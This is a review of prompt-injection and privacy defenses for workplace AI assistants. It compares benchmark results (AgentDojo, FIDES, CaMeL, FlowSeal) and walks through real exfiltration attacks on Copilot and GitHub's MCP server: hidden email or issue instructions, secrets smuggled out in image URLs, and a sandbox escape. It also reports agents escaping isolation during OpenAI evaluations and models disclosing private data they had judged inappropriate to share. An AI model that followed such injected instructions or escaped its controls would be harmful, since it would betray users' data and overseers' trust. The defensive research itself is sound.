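*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: a Slack team chat, a bank, a travel booking service, and a workspace with email, calendar and files. A typical user task is to summarize the unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. The benchmark also has injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. To stage an attack, the software puts the attacker's instructions where a stranger's text could plausibly appear, such as the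 body of an email, and then gives the assistant its user task.

Testers usually pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The Slack environment has 21 user tasks and five injection tasks, which makes 105 attacks. The first version of the benchmark had 629 such pairs, and the total has since passed 900. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts this as an advantage over using a language model as the judge. But the code misclassifies some runs, and a few errors matter when almost no attacks succeed.

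### FIDES in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with all 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, and averaged the results over five runs. They used two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1. The attacker in their tests knows which tools the assistant has and specifies the calls it should make.

Against an unprotected assistant running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded, including 60 in Slack. With FIDES enforcing its policies, none did. Both totals come from a manual review; AgentDojo's own code had counted 160 and 3. Some of the discarded cases were scoring errors, such as a forbidden tool call that the code counted as a success even though FIDES had blocked it. Others are more debatable, such as one in which the attacker's text made the assistant tell the user to visit a particular place. Costa and colleagues excluded it because it changed only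 the wording of the answer, but a user might still act on the advice.

The policy checks were essential to this result. With them switched off, 21 attacks got through FIDES, about as many as the 20 that got through a simpler defense that removes unneeded tools at the start of each task. An ordinary assistant with a context label and the same kind of checks also stopped every attack. FIDES finishes more tasks than that assistant because it keeps untrusted text in variables and out of the context. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

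| Assistant | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, simple tracking | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, unprotected | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, simple tracking | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

FIDES lowered the unweighted average score across the four environments by 34 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. Travel was the exception to the general pattern. Many travel tools are allowed to run after the assistant has read untrusted text, so simple tracking blocked little there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables.

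A better model can make up only part of the drop in completed tasks. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the right next step depends on what a tool returns, as when a user asks the assistant to follow the payment instructions in a file. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on tool output in this way, and FIDES often refuses them by design. A perfect model could therefore count on completing only about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks, and o1 came close to both figures. In the workspace environment, which is most like Dana's job, only 5% of tasks depend on tool output. There, FIDES with o1 completed 5.5 percentage points fewer tasks than unprotected o1.

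Some tasks were completed partly by luck. In one, the user asked the assistant to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The assistant judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount alone, without opening the untrusted transaction descriptions. It then changed the password, which the policy allowed because the context was still trusted.

### What the FIDES test left out

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if at least one injection task used it. This tests the checks cleanly, but it excludes attacks through fields wrongly marked as trusted. A firm could face such attacks because it has no list of the fields attackers will use.

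The test's payment policy was also lenient. It checked whether the decision to pay came from a trusted context, but not the labels on the payment details. If Dana asked the assistant to pay an invoice, a forged account number could therefore pass from the invoice into the payment through a variable. FIDES can also check the details, but that would block more legitimate payments.

The test's largest gap concerns who may read what. The test hid only untrusted data, and most of the tools that send data followed the either-or rule, so a private but trusted document could enter the context and be sent to the wrong colleague without breaking any rule in force. The score of zero is good evidence that FIDES stops outsiders from steering an assistant, but weak evidence that it enforces reader sets.

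### Counting approvals instead of failures

Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of labels because they credit an unprotected assistant with every task it finishes, as if it needed no supervision. In practice, products often require the user's approval before acting. GitHub's coding assistant, for instance, requires approval for any tool call that does more than read. A labeled assistant needs approval only when a call fails its policy.

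They therefore measure the share of tasks an assistant completes with at most *k* approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with k or fewer approvals) / (all tasks)

Earlier tests compared labeled assistants allowed no approvals (k = 0) with unprotected ones that had effectively unlimited approvals. Kolluri and colleagues also count the approvals used across all completed tasks. On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. PRUDENTIA, their policy-aware version of FIDES, cut them by a factor of up to 1.9. With no approvals, it also completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, where the right steps never depend on untrusted text.

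This count is a fairer measure of the burden when a user is available to approve calls. But it assumes that the user approves the right ones, and the researchers took it from runs without attacks, so it doesn't show whether a person would notice the one request in twenty that an attacker had caused.

### CaMeL with newer models

Two papers summarize CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo favorably. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that the drop in completed tasks was comparatively modest and that CaMeL was much more secure than several lighter defenses, including one that marks untrusted text for the model.

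*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports less encouraging results from rerunning CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without its label checks and 4 to 6 with them.

Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, in which the model acts by writing short programs in Haskell. Haskell's type checker rejects a program before it runs if the program could do something the developer hasn't allowed, such as writing to an arbitrary file. An existing Haskell library tracks labels while the program runs. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the model look at a result and write another program in response. ELBA completed 14 to 18 tasks without label checks and 8 to 10 with them, but took about three times as long as CaMeL.

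Slack is an especially hard environment for CaMeL because many of its tasks require reacting to what other people have written. The rerun therefore doesn't refute the favorable summaries, which cover all of AgentDojo. Slack also has only 21 tasks, so each one changes the score by nearly five percentage points. But the gap between scores with and without the checks is far too large to be noise, and it remains with better models.

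### Attacks that wait for a later request

AgentDojo resets the assistant after every task, but a workplace assistant may remember earlier tasks. *SPA*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user tells the assistant to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday, and the account number from the untrusted invoice determines where the money goes.

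SPA plans each request before any tool runs. It stores results that may be useful later, along with their labels. When the model plans a later request, it sees a description of each stored item but not the contents.

To test this, the researchers rewrote AgentDojo's 97 tasks as conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests need results from earlier ones. They ran the original and rewritten tasks on a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, using the same type of attack as Costa and colleagues.

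| | Single request | Several requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, labels off | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed, labels on | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Attacks succeeding, labels off | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Attacks succeeding, labels on | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The 0.2% probably overstates the risk. It amounts to about two runs, and *SPA* describes two runs in which AgentDojo recorded a successful attack even though the label check had rejected the plan.

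Planning first provides most of the security. With labels off, only four of the 949 single-request attacks succeeded, all against the same banking task. Labels stopped those four but reduced the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points, which is a very poor trade judged on these attacks alone.

Two of SPA's design choices help explain why it fails some harmless requests. It checks every detail of a tool call, including the account number that the FIDES test would have let through. It also gives the model only one attempt per request, whereas FIDES lets the model try again. The model gets no explanation when the check rejects its plan, so it can't revise an unsafe plan until it passes, but it can't repair a harmless one either. In SPA's single-request test, the label check stopped about 53% of all runs, usually because a plan passed text from a tool into an action that required trusted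 input. *SPA* suggests labeling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each detail of a call, and letting someone vouch for particular data.

The labeled memory worked well. When an earlier request had saved the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with labels on and 95.4% with labels off. It is less clear whether labeled memory would withstand an attack that lies dormant in memory until a later request. In a comparison run with labels off, the researchers let the model read the stored contents directly, which ought to be dangerous, but the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. *SPA* acknowledges that the attack was not designed to lie dormant, so it hardly tested the danger that labeled memory is meant to prevent.

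### Estimating which inputs mattered

Labels would block less if they covered only the inputs that affected an output. If Siddiqui and colleagues' method, described above, discards an input that mattered, the answer can get worse, but its label is still correct because the model writes the answer again without the discarded inputs. According to Costa and colleagues, the second answer is about as useful as one written from the full context.

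*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system designed to audit the record of a finished session. It estimates influence without running the assistant again. NeuroTaint first plants a unique code in text from an untrusted source and looks for that code in later tool calls. It then looks for shared strings of characters, and then for passages with a similar meaning. If all of these checks fail, it tries to catch implicit flows by using a language model to estimate whether the assistant would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral.

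Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 existing frameworks for building assistants, with GPT-4.1 mini as the model. In 200 scenarios, untrusted text influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. A baseline modeled on FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms.

That comparison is unfair to FIDES. The baseline looked for known paths from one tool to another, and it flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it didn't recognize their tools. FIDES's actual context label would catch every flow within a single conversation, but it would also raise many false alarms when the assistant read untrusted text and then did something unrelated to it.

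An error rate of 13 in 200 is good for an audit, where a miss means that an investigator overlooks one incident. The same rate would be much more serious in a system that used the estimate to remove labels, because each missed influence would leave a piece of text with too permissive a label, and the policy check would let it through. The designers could no longer promise that no input can cause a forbidden flow, only that few of the tested inputs did. An attacker could also make misses more likely by having the assistant paraphrase text, since NeuroTaint missed 10 of the 85 flows that it could recognize only by their meaning.

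### Models that resist on their own

Labels would not be worth adding if new models ignored injected instructions without them, and there is evidence that they mostly do. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, with the label checks switched off, all four models resisted all 105 Slack attacks in each of three wordings. In Costa and colleagues' 2025 tests, 60 Slack attacks succeeded against GPT-4o. The improvement is large, but the two assistants worked differently, so the change of model may not account for all of it. The improvement also means that AgentDojo's standard attacks can no longer show which defense is safer.

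A perfect score on known attacks is limited evidence about new ones. Even for attacks like these, 315 failed attempts in a row are compatible with a true attack success rate of about 1%. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train their models against it. Zhou and colleagues point to GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated system for finding attacks, which consistently got past the defenses of GPT-5.5.

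Cai and colleagues' results also suggest that resistance is incomplete. When they replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of expected flows that NeuroTaint found dropped from 94% to 55%, apparently because the stronger model often stopped before taking the sensitive action, but over half of the flows still occurred. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always defeat defenses inside the model, based on how they repeatedly defeated the defenses of image classifiers. The recent progress on AgentDojo is some evidence against this prediction.

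Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens if the model fails to resist the attack. Whenever a part of ELBA received text containing the attacker's instructions, the researchers deleted the real task and left only the attacker's text. The table shows the results of 735 such runs for each model.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, checks off | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
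|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 67% | 40% |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's code counted 29 attacks as successful, but in each one the assistant had only visited a fixed web address, which revealed no data. Zhou and colleagues say the policy would have blocked an address with data written into it, or any web request after the assistant had read something sensitive.

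The value of labels against injection therefore depends on how often a model's own resistance fails, which nobody knows for attacks that haven't been invented yet. If it fails once in 1,000 attacks, then by the figures in the table, the checks would prevent a harmful action in roughly one attack out of every 2,400 to 6,500, while lowering the share of tasks the assistant completes by 23 to 33 percentage points. Few people would accept that trade-off for help with their own notes, but it could be reasonable for an assistant that pays invoices or emails outsiders unattended, because a single successful attack may do serious harm and attackers can try as often as they like.

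Two other points favor keeping the checks outside the model. First, the checks apply whatever causes a bad action, including an honest mistake or a misbehaving model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a case in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case also shows that the checking software has to withstand attack by the model. Second, a failed check need not end the task. If the assistant asks the user about the blocked call, as PRUDENTIA does, much of the loss in the table turns into interruptions. If the model also resists most injections, the blocked call is more likely to be one the user wants.

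## Tests of oversharing when nothing is injected

Dana's email would have revealed the redundancies to the team even without an attacker. AgentDojo can't measure failures like this because all its attacks rely on planted instructions. Other researchers have built tests in which an assistant does ordinary work while holding information it should keep private, and a few in which somebody tries to coax the information out. Most of these tests use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, to judge disclosures.

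### Contextual integrity

Under this theory, a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the relationship and purpose behind it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that describe a flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender shares the information). For example, a nurse may give a patient's diagnosis to a specialist who will treat the patient, but giving it to the patient's employer would be inappropriate.

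A reader set specifies only who may receive information. The director may read the finance email, so a reader set would let the assistant mention the redundancies in a message to the director about parking spaces. A reader set can also be too strict, as with the customer who asked when the steel would arrive.

Most norms about disclosure, unlike reader sets, are unwritten, so tests usually rely on another language model to judge which disclosures were wrong.

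### Sending information at work

Fu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built 125 simulated office cases. In each one, an employee asks the assistant to gather some information and send it to a superior, a subordinate, a close colleague, someone in another part of the organization or an outsider. The assistant's searches turn up four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get. Five of the nine models they tested did as follows:

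| Model | Cases with a leak | Sensitive items leaked | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, possibly because the smaller ones missed sensitive details in long documents.

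*MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar effect in assistants that remember conversations. It simulated 50 people talking over 15 days, then had one person ask another's assistant about a third, for example what Alice had said about a medical appointment. When the system gave the model exactly the right passages, the model leaked heavily. Ordinary memory systems leaked less, but only because they failed to find the protected fact, so better search would make them leak more.

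In the office cases, the models generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, and they leaked more to superiors than to subordinates. GPT-5 leaked more when the user asked it to be thorough, and the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled when the user also listed the sources to consult. Telling GPT-5 to consider whether each item suited the recipient reduced the share of cases with a leak only from 27.8% to 22.1%, and the share of needed items it passed on fell to 84.9%.

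Fu and colleagues did not test labels. A request for thoroughness would not weaken a reader-set check. But their simulated documents can mix sensitive material with harmless text, as a real meeting transcript does, so someone would have to label individual passages.

The percentages are fairly rough. GPT-5.2 generated most of the material and judged the results, and human reviewers agreed with 83% to 91% of its judgments about what the assistant had disclosed. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which describes a similar test for assistants that operate a computer, warns against reading such rates as estimates of real harm, because the cases are deliberately difficult and norms differ between organizations. The office test included nothing newer than GPT-5, so current models may do better. However, the OpenAI models it included showed no steady improvement, unlike the clear progress on AgentDojo's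 attacks.

### Personal details in the wrong place

In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave assistants 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a platform for software projects. In one task, the user asked for a comment on a proposed code change and supplied a chat between coworkers as background. The chat mentioned that Rachel would soon be away, and the assistant included this in the comment.

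GPT-4o leaked in 36% of tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. A prompt that explained what to leave out, with worked examples, cut GPT-4o's leak rate to 8.5%, while its task completion rate fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. Most of the improvement across models came from forum posts. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 forum-post tasks without the prompt, and in 18 with it. In the other 150 tasks, the count fell only from 73 to 55.

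Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they should share the sensitive details, and concluded that the answers make models look much safer than they are. Their comparison appears to contain a mistake, because its figures for privacy during tasks are identical to the task-completion scores in the main results for all five models. If the privacy scores from those results are used instead, GPT-4o mini still scores much higher when questioned (89%) than when working (54%), but GPT-4 Turbo's two scores are nearly equal, and both Llama models score higher when working.

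*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the gap, using 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark. The model examined identified the private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, yet leaked it in 33.1% of cases. In the cases with leaks, the model's written reasoning was almost entirely about finishing the task.

Wang and colleagues' PrivacyChecker has the model list every flow that its next action would cause, describe each in the five terms of contextual integrity, and decide whether it is appropriate before writing anything. This cut the leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o but made the model slightly less helpful. With DeepSeek-R1, 36 leaks remained. In 18 of them, the model had classified a bad flow as acceptable. In another 11, it had correctly classified the flow as inappropriate but included the information anyway. A check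 in code could have prevented those 11 by enforcing the model's classification.

### Leaks that build up over time

A low leak rate per message can still expose a lot about someone who uses an assistant every day. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tested models by giving them about 147 remembered facts on each of ten fictional people and having the models write messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or booking a medical examination. A person's income belongs in the loan application but not in the message to the doctor.

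The measure was the share of facts that a model disclosed in at least one task where it should not have. For GPT-5, this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running every task five times raised it to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. In one message, a model told a university's financial aid office the date a doctor raised the user's dose of blood pressure medication. GPT-5 also included only 57% of the facts the recipients needed.

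Labels on individual facts could express many of these rules, since each task has its own recipient. However, 147 facts and 46 tasks would require about 6,700 decisions per person. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 make them while imitating people with three different attitudes to privacy, and counted only the clear cases on which all three agreed. They also scored cautiously, counting a fact as disclosed only if the message stated it in full. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticizes the benchmark because many of its facts make sense only alongside others, and because the released data lacks many of the labels, making the results hard to reproduce.

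Training can reduce these leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks. Once it had been given training meant to teach it what to share in which context, it leaked fewer than 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness can make a model volunteer private details where they don't belong. A firm that fine-tunes its assistant would therefore have to test it again.

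### FlowSeal

The tests described so far involve no adversary, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies people who try to get private information through ordinary-looking requests. In its running example, Jane's assistant holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants to learn it.

Their main comparison is with a defense that tells the model to verify who is asking and to wait for Mark's consent. Those instructions worked well against people who lied about having consent, but failed when the model did not recognize the conversation as a request for information. Shim and colleagues tested three such attacks. The first produces an explicit flow into a shared document. The second produces an implicit flow, in which the records the assistant leaves unchanged reveal which ones are true. In the third, the request arrives through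 one channel and the data leaves through another.

FlowSeal, the paper's own defense, uses code to decide when a check is needed. Someone first registers each sensitive record, listing its owner and the people who may receive it, either by hand or from existing access lists. Whenever the assistant tries to write or share something, the code checks the destination. It allows recipients on the owner's trusted list and refuses those on a blocked list. For everyone else, if any protected record is off limits to that recipient, the code calls a second language model as a judge. The judge sees only the protected records and the proposed text, and answers "safe" or "blocked". The assistant can also ask the owner for consent.

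In Denning's notation, content *c* may go to destination *d* only if

label(c) → label(d), or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

where *declassify* is the judge. The judge has a narrower job than PrivacyChecker does. It decides whether the text reveals anything from a protected record, while the owner decides whether sharing that record is appropriate.

The table gives the share of sensitive items leaked. Each figure comes from 105 scenarios, run three times.

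| Kind of flow | Consent instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow into a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Implicit flow through what the assistant leaves unchanged | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

(For the consent instructions in the third attack, the paper's text gives 38.5% but its table gives 43.8%.) FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of the other defenses on this measure, an earlier and simpler set of consent instructions, completed 75.9% but leaked 31.8% in the first attack. The consent instructions in the table completed only 44.7%, so FlowSeal did better than them on both leakage and task completion.

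### A language model as judge

Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a protected record can reach an outside destination "unless declassify(c, d) erroneously returns SAFE". This exception covers most of what the system does, because FlowSeal treats every registered record as if the assistant had already read it. The labels therefore flag almost any message to an unfamiliar recipient, and the declassify judge decides whether to send it. The proof guarantees that the judge checks every flagged message, but only testing can show how often its decisions are right.

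Shim and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by removing or changing it. The leaks are for the shared-document attack.

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the assistant | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No check on outgoing calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Judge always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Judge always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

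When the judge always blocks, the assistant completes nothing, because the test treats every recipient as unfamiliar and no owner responds to requests for consent. The system therefore needs the judge's approvals to be usable. The measured leak rate in that version was still 1.3%, either because data left by an unchecked route or because the scoring was slightly off, so a result of 0.5% is hard to distinguish from zero.

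The 8.8% is more worrying. Shim and colleagues say that the instructions to the assistant are not critical to security, because the code will block a leak even if the assistant ignores them. But without the instructions, the leak rate was more than 17 times as high. The low headline figure seems to depend partly on the cooperation of the assistant, which the attacks are designed to confuse.

An attacker may also be able to try again. In the implicit-flow attack, 2.4% of runs with FlowSeal leaked something, so 29 independent attempts would give the attacker an even chance of success. The judge doesn't see the conversation, which protects it from much of the attacker's framing, but it still reads the proposed message, and an attacker can influence that message's wording. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that someone might also split a fact across several messages that each look harmless to the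 judge.

Two other gaps are missing labels and incomplete mediation. In one failed test, the assistant disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered as sensitive. The published algorithm also checks only the tools on its lists of reading, writing and sharing functions. If a firm connected a new tool and forgot to classify it, the tool would run unchecked and become an unguarded sink. Refusing unlisted tools by default would prevent this.

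FlowSeal's biggest drawback for office use may be that it blocks appropriate disclosures. The harmless tasks above needed no protected data, but a separate test used legitimate requests for data that the owner would agree to share if asked. Only 32.7% of the items reached the recipient under FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defenses. Shim and colleagues attribute this to FlowSeal asking for consent less often. That explains only part of the gap, because FlowSeal made about a quarter fewer requests than the consent instructions but delivered only about half as much.

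They also ran a small test of the implicit-flow attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, using a live version of PrivacyLens that Wang and colleagues developed. PrivacyChecker leaked 34.7% of the items and FlowSeal leaked none. PrivacyChecker failed because the attacker's page supplied a plausible reason for sharing, which the model accepted as the transmission principle. The test may have missed leaks from FlowSeal, because the scoring counted only facts that appeared word for word, and an implicit flow can reveal a fact without repeating it.

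### The comparison with FIDES

In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code makes the policy check, not the language model. Shim and colleagues incorrectly say that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the model, which would make it vulnerable to their attacks.

Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES against their attacks, but its algorithm suggests how it would respond. Suppose Jane's assistant has read the diagnosis and tries to edit a page that Emily can open. The edit carries the context label, which excludes Emily. If the firm requires every recipient to be in the reader set, FIDES refuses the edit, whether the edit would reveal the diagnosis directly or through what it leaves unchanged. Under the looser rule that lets a trusted context send anything, the edit could go through if the firm treated Emily's messages as trusted.

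The strict rule would also stop the assistant from sending Emily general advice after it had read the diagnosis, much as the judge that always blocks would. FIDES would do better if the assistant never opened Mark's records or kept them in variables. When a reply must use a document that mixes private and shareable facts, FIDES would need Jane's approval, whereas FlowSeal would let the judge decide.

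## Reports of data exfiltration from workplace assistants

Security researchers have repeatedly made released assistants, most often Microsoft's, leak private data to outsiders. Their attacks had to get past real products' defenses, which benchmarks leave out. None of the reports below names a victim. In most cases the data left through an action few people would think of as sending data, such as displaying a picture, so labels would have helped only if the designers had counted that action as a sink.

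### EchoLeak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open, click or approve anything. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model. Later, the victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search fetches the email along with internal material, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attack could reach everything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had found in the victim's mail, files and chats.

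The attack got past several Microsoft defenses. A classifier meant to block prompt injections missed the email, which read like a request to a colleague and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognized only some link formats. The victim's browser loaded images only from approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own, but one approved service, part of Teams, would fetch any web address on request. Copilot put the secret into an image address, the browser passed that address to Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

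The browser's list did what it was written to do, but it checked only the first stop on the data's journey.

FIDES does not normally check the assistant's final answer, which is where EchoLeak's image appeared. A Copilot that labeled its data but had the same exemption could have leaked in the same way. If the image request had been checked, both basic FIDES policies would have blocked it, because the context contained untrusted text and the attacker's server was not a permitted reader of the victim's files.

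According to Willison (2025), Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 11. Willison's short comment, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, takes its title from Ravia's report. Ravia says that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

### A public issue and a private repository

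GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, lets an assistant read and change repositories through the user's own account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger could use the server to read private repositories.

Strangers can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers filed one that asked for information from the owner's other repositories. An agent working for the owner read the issue, looked through the private repositories and published what it found in a public pull request (a proposed change to the project).

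heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack relied on the agent having the same access as its user, not on a bug in the server. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, adds that the user had approved every tool involved, so a list of permitted tools would not have stopped the attack. Arora found no official response from GitHub. Maple, in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub*, knew of no real-world attack and saw no easy, complete fix.

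In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. An assistant that permanently lacks any one of the three is safe from this kind of theft but much less useful. Labels let an assistant keep all three, because the check blocks sending only when the context contains data that the recipient may not read.

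This case is the easiest for a reader-set check. GitHub already records who may read each private repository, and everyone may read a public pull request, so the software can compare the two sets of readers without anyone writing new labels. The drawback is label creep. After reading private code, the agent can't contribute to a public project in the same conversation, even to correct a spelling mistake. A developer who works on both would need separate sessions.

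In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a narrower measure that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan should catch a leaked password, but it wouldn't detect a paragraph about an unannounced product. GitHub has since added labels too.

### Prompts that arrive in a link

The security company Varonis found two attacks in which the instructions came from a web link instead of an email. The link opened a genuine Microsoft page and contained a prompt, which Copilot followed as if the victim had typed it.

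Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's company search, which could reach the victim's mail, calendar and files. As in EchoLeak, the data left in an image address, this time relayed through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft had a filter that turned image code into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image.

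Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which can hold company data when people connect their work accounts to it. The sink was Copilot's ability to fetch and summarize a web page. Copilot put data from a connected mailbox into the page's address and then requested the page. The request went through even if the victim closed the browser tab immediately. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix on August 18, 2026.

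An attacker could also encode the stolen text to get it past filters that look for passwords, but encoding would not remove any label on the text.

Another part of CoSnitch worked without a special link. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a hostile web page, the page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory. These instructions would then affect later conversations, even after the user changed passwords. An integrity label saved with each memory, as in *SPA*, would have shown that the instructions came from an untrusted web page.

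Links of this kind expose a weakness in the either-or rule, which lets a trusted context send data to anyone. FIDES would treat a prompt from a link as trusted, as if the user had typed it, and if Copilot then read only internal mail, the rule would let the data out. A strict reader-set check would still block the transfer, because the attacker's server is not permitted to read the mail. The software could also treat text supplied by a link as untrusted until the user confirms it.

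### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, a year and a half after EchoLeak, the same research group, now named Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Each began with an email that the victim never had to open, but they differed in how the data got out. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not follow plainly worded commands in the email but could be made to follow instructions that resembled legitimate requests.

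The first used an image in Copilot's answer and again relayed data through Bing. Antipov notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click. Varonis described SearchLeak as fixed in mid-June, and Cato sent Microsoft its reports between July 29 and August 20. The earlier fix had evidently not blocked every way of using Bing to pass data on.

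The second used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for personal work files. The attack made Copilot save a document containing a link with private data in the address. Microsoft's background software later followed the link. According to Antipov, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.

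The third used the sandbox, an isolated environment where Copilot runs the code it writes. Microsoft states in its documentation that the sandbox allows no traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation, and code running inside it sent data directly to an outside server.

Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on September 17, the file flaw on November 11 and the Bing flaw on November 15, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The Bing fix took at least 87 days. Microsoft made all three changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

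The file attack is the best argument for labels that stay attached to data. If Dana's assistant saves a document in Dana's own folder, a reader-set check will approve, because only Dana can open it. The leak happens later, when a background program reads the document and no language model is running. To prevent it, either the check has to inspect every link in the document when it is saved, or the document has to keep its label and the background program has to obey it. Flume and HiStar took the second approach, but they controlled every program on the machine. Microsoft would have to do the same across a large set of online services.

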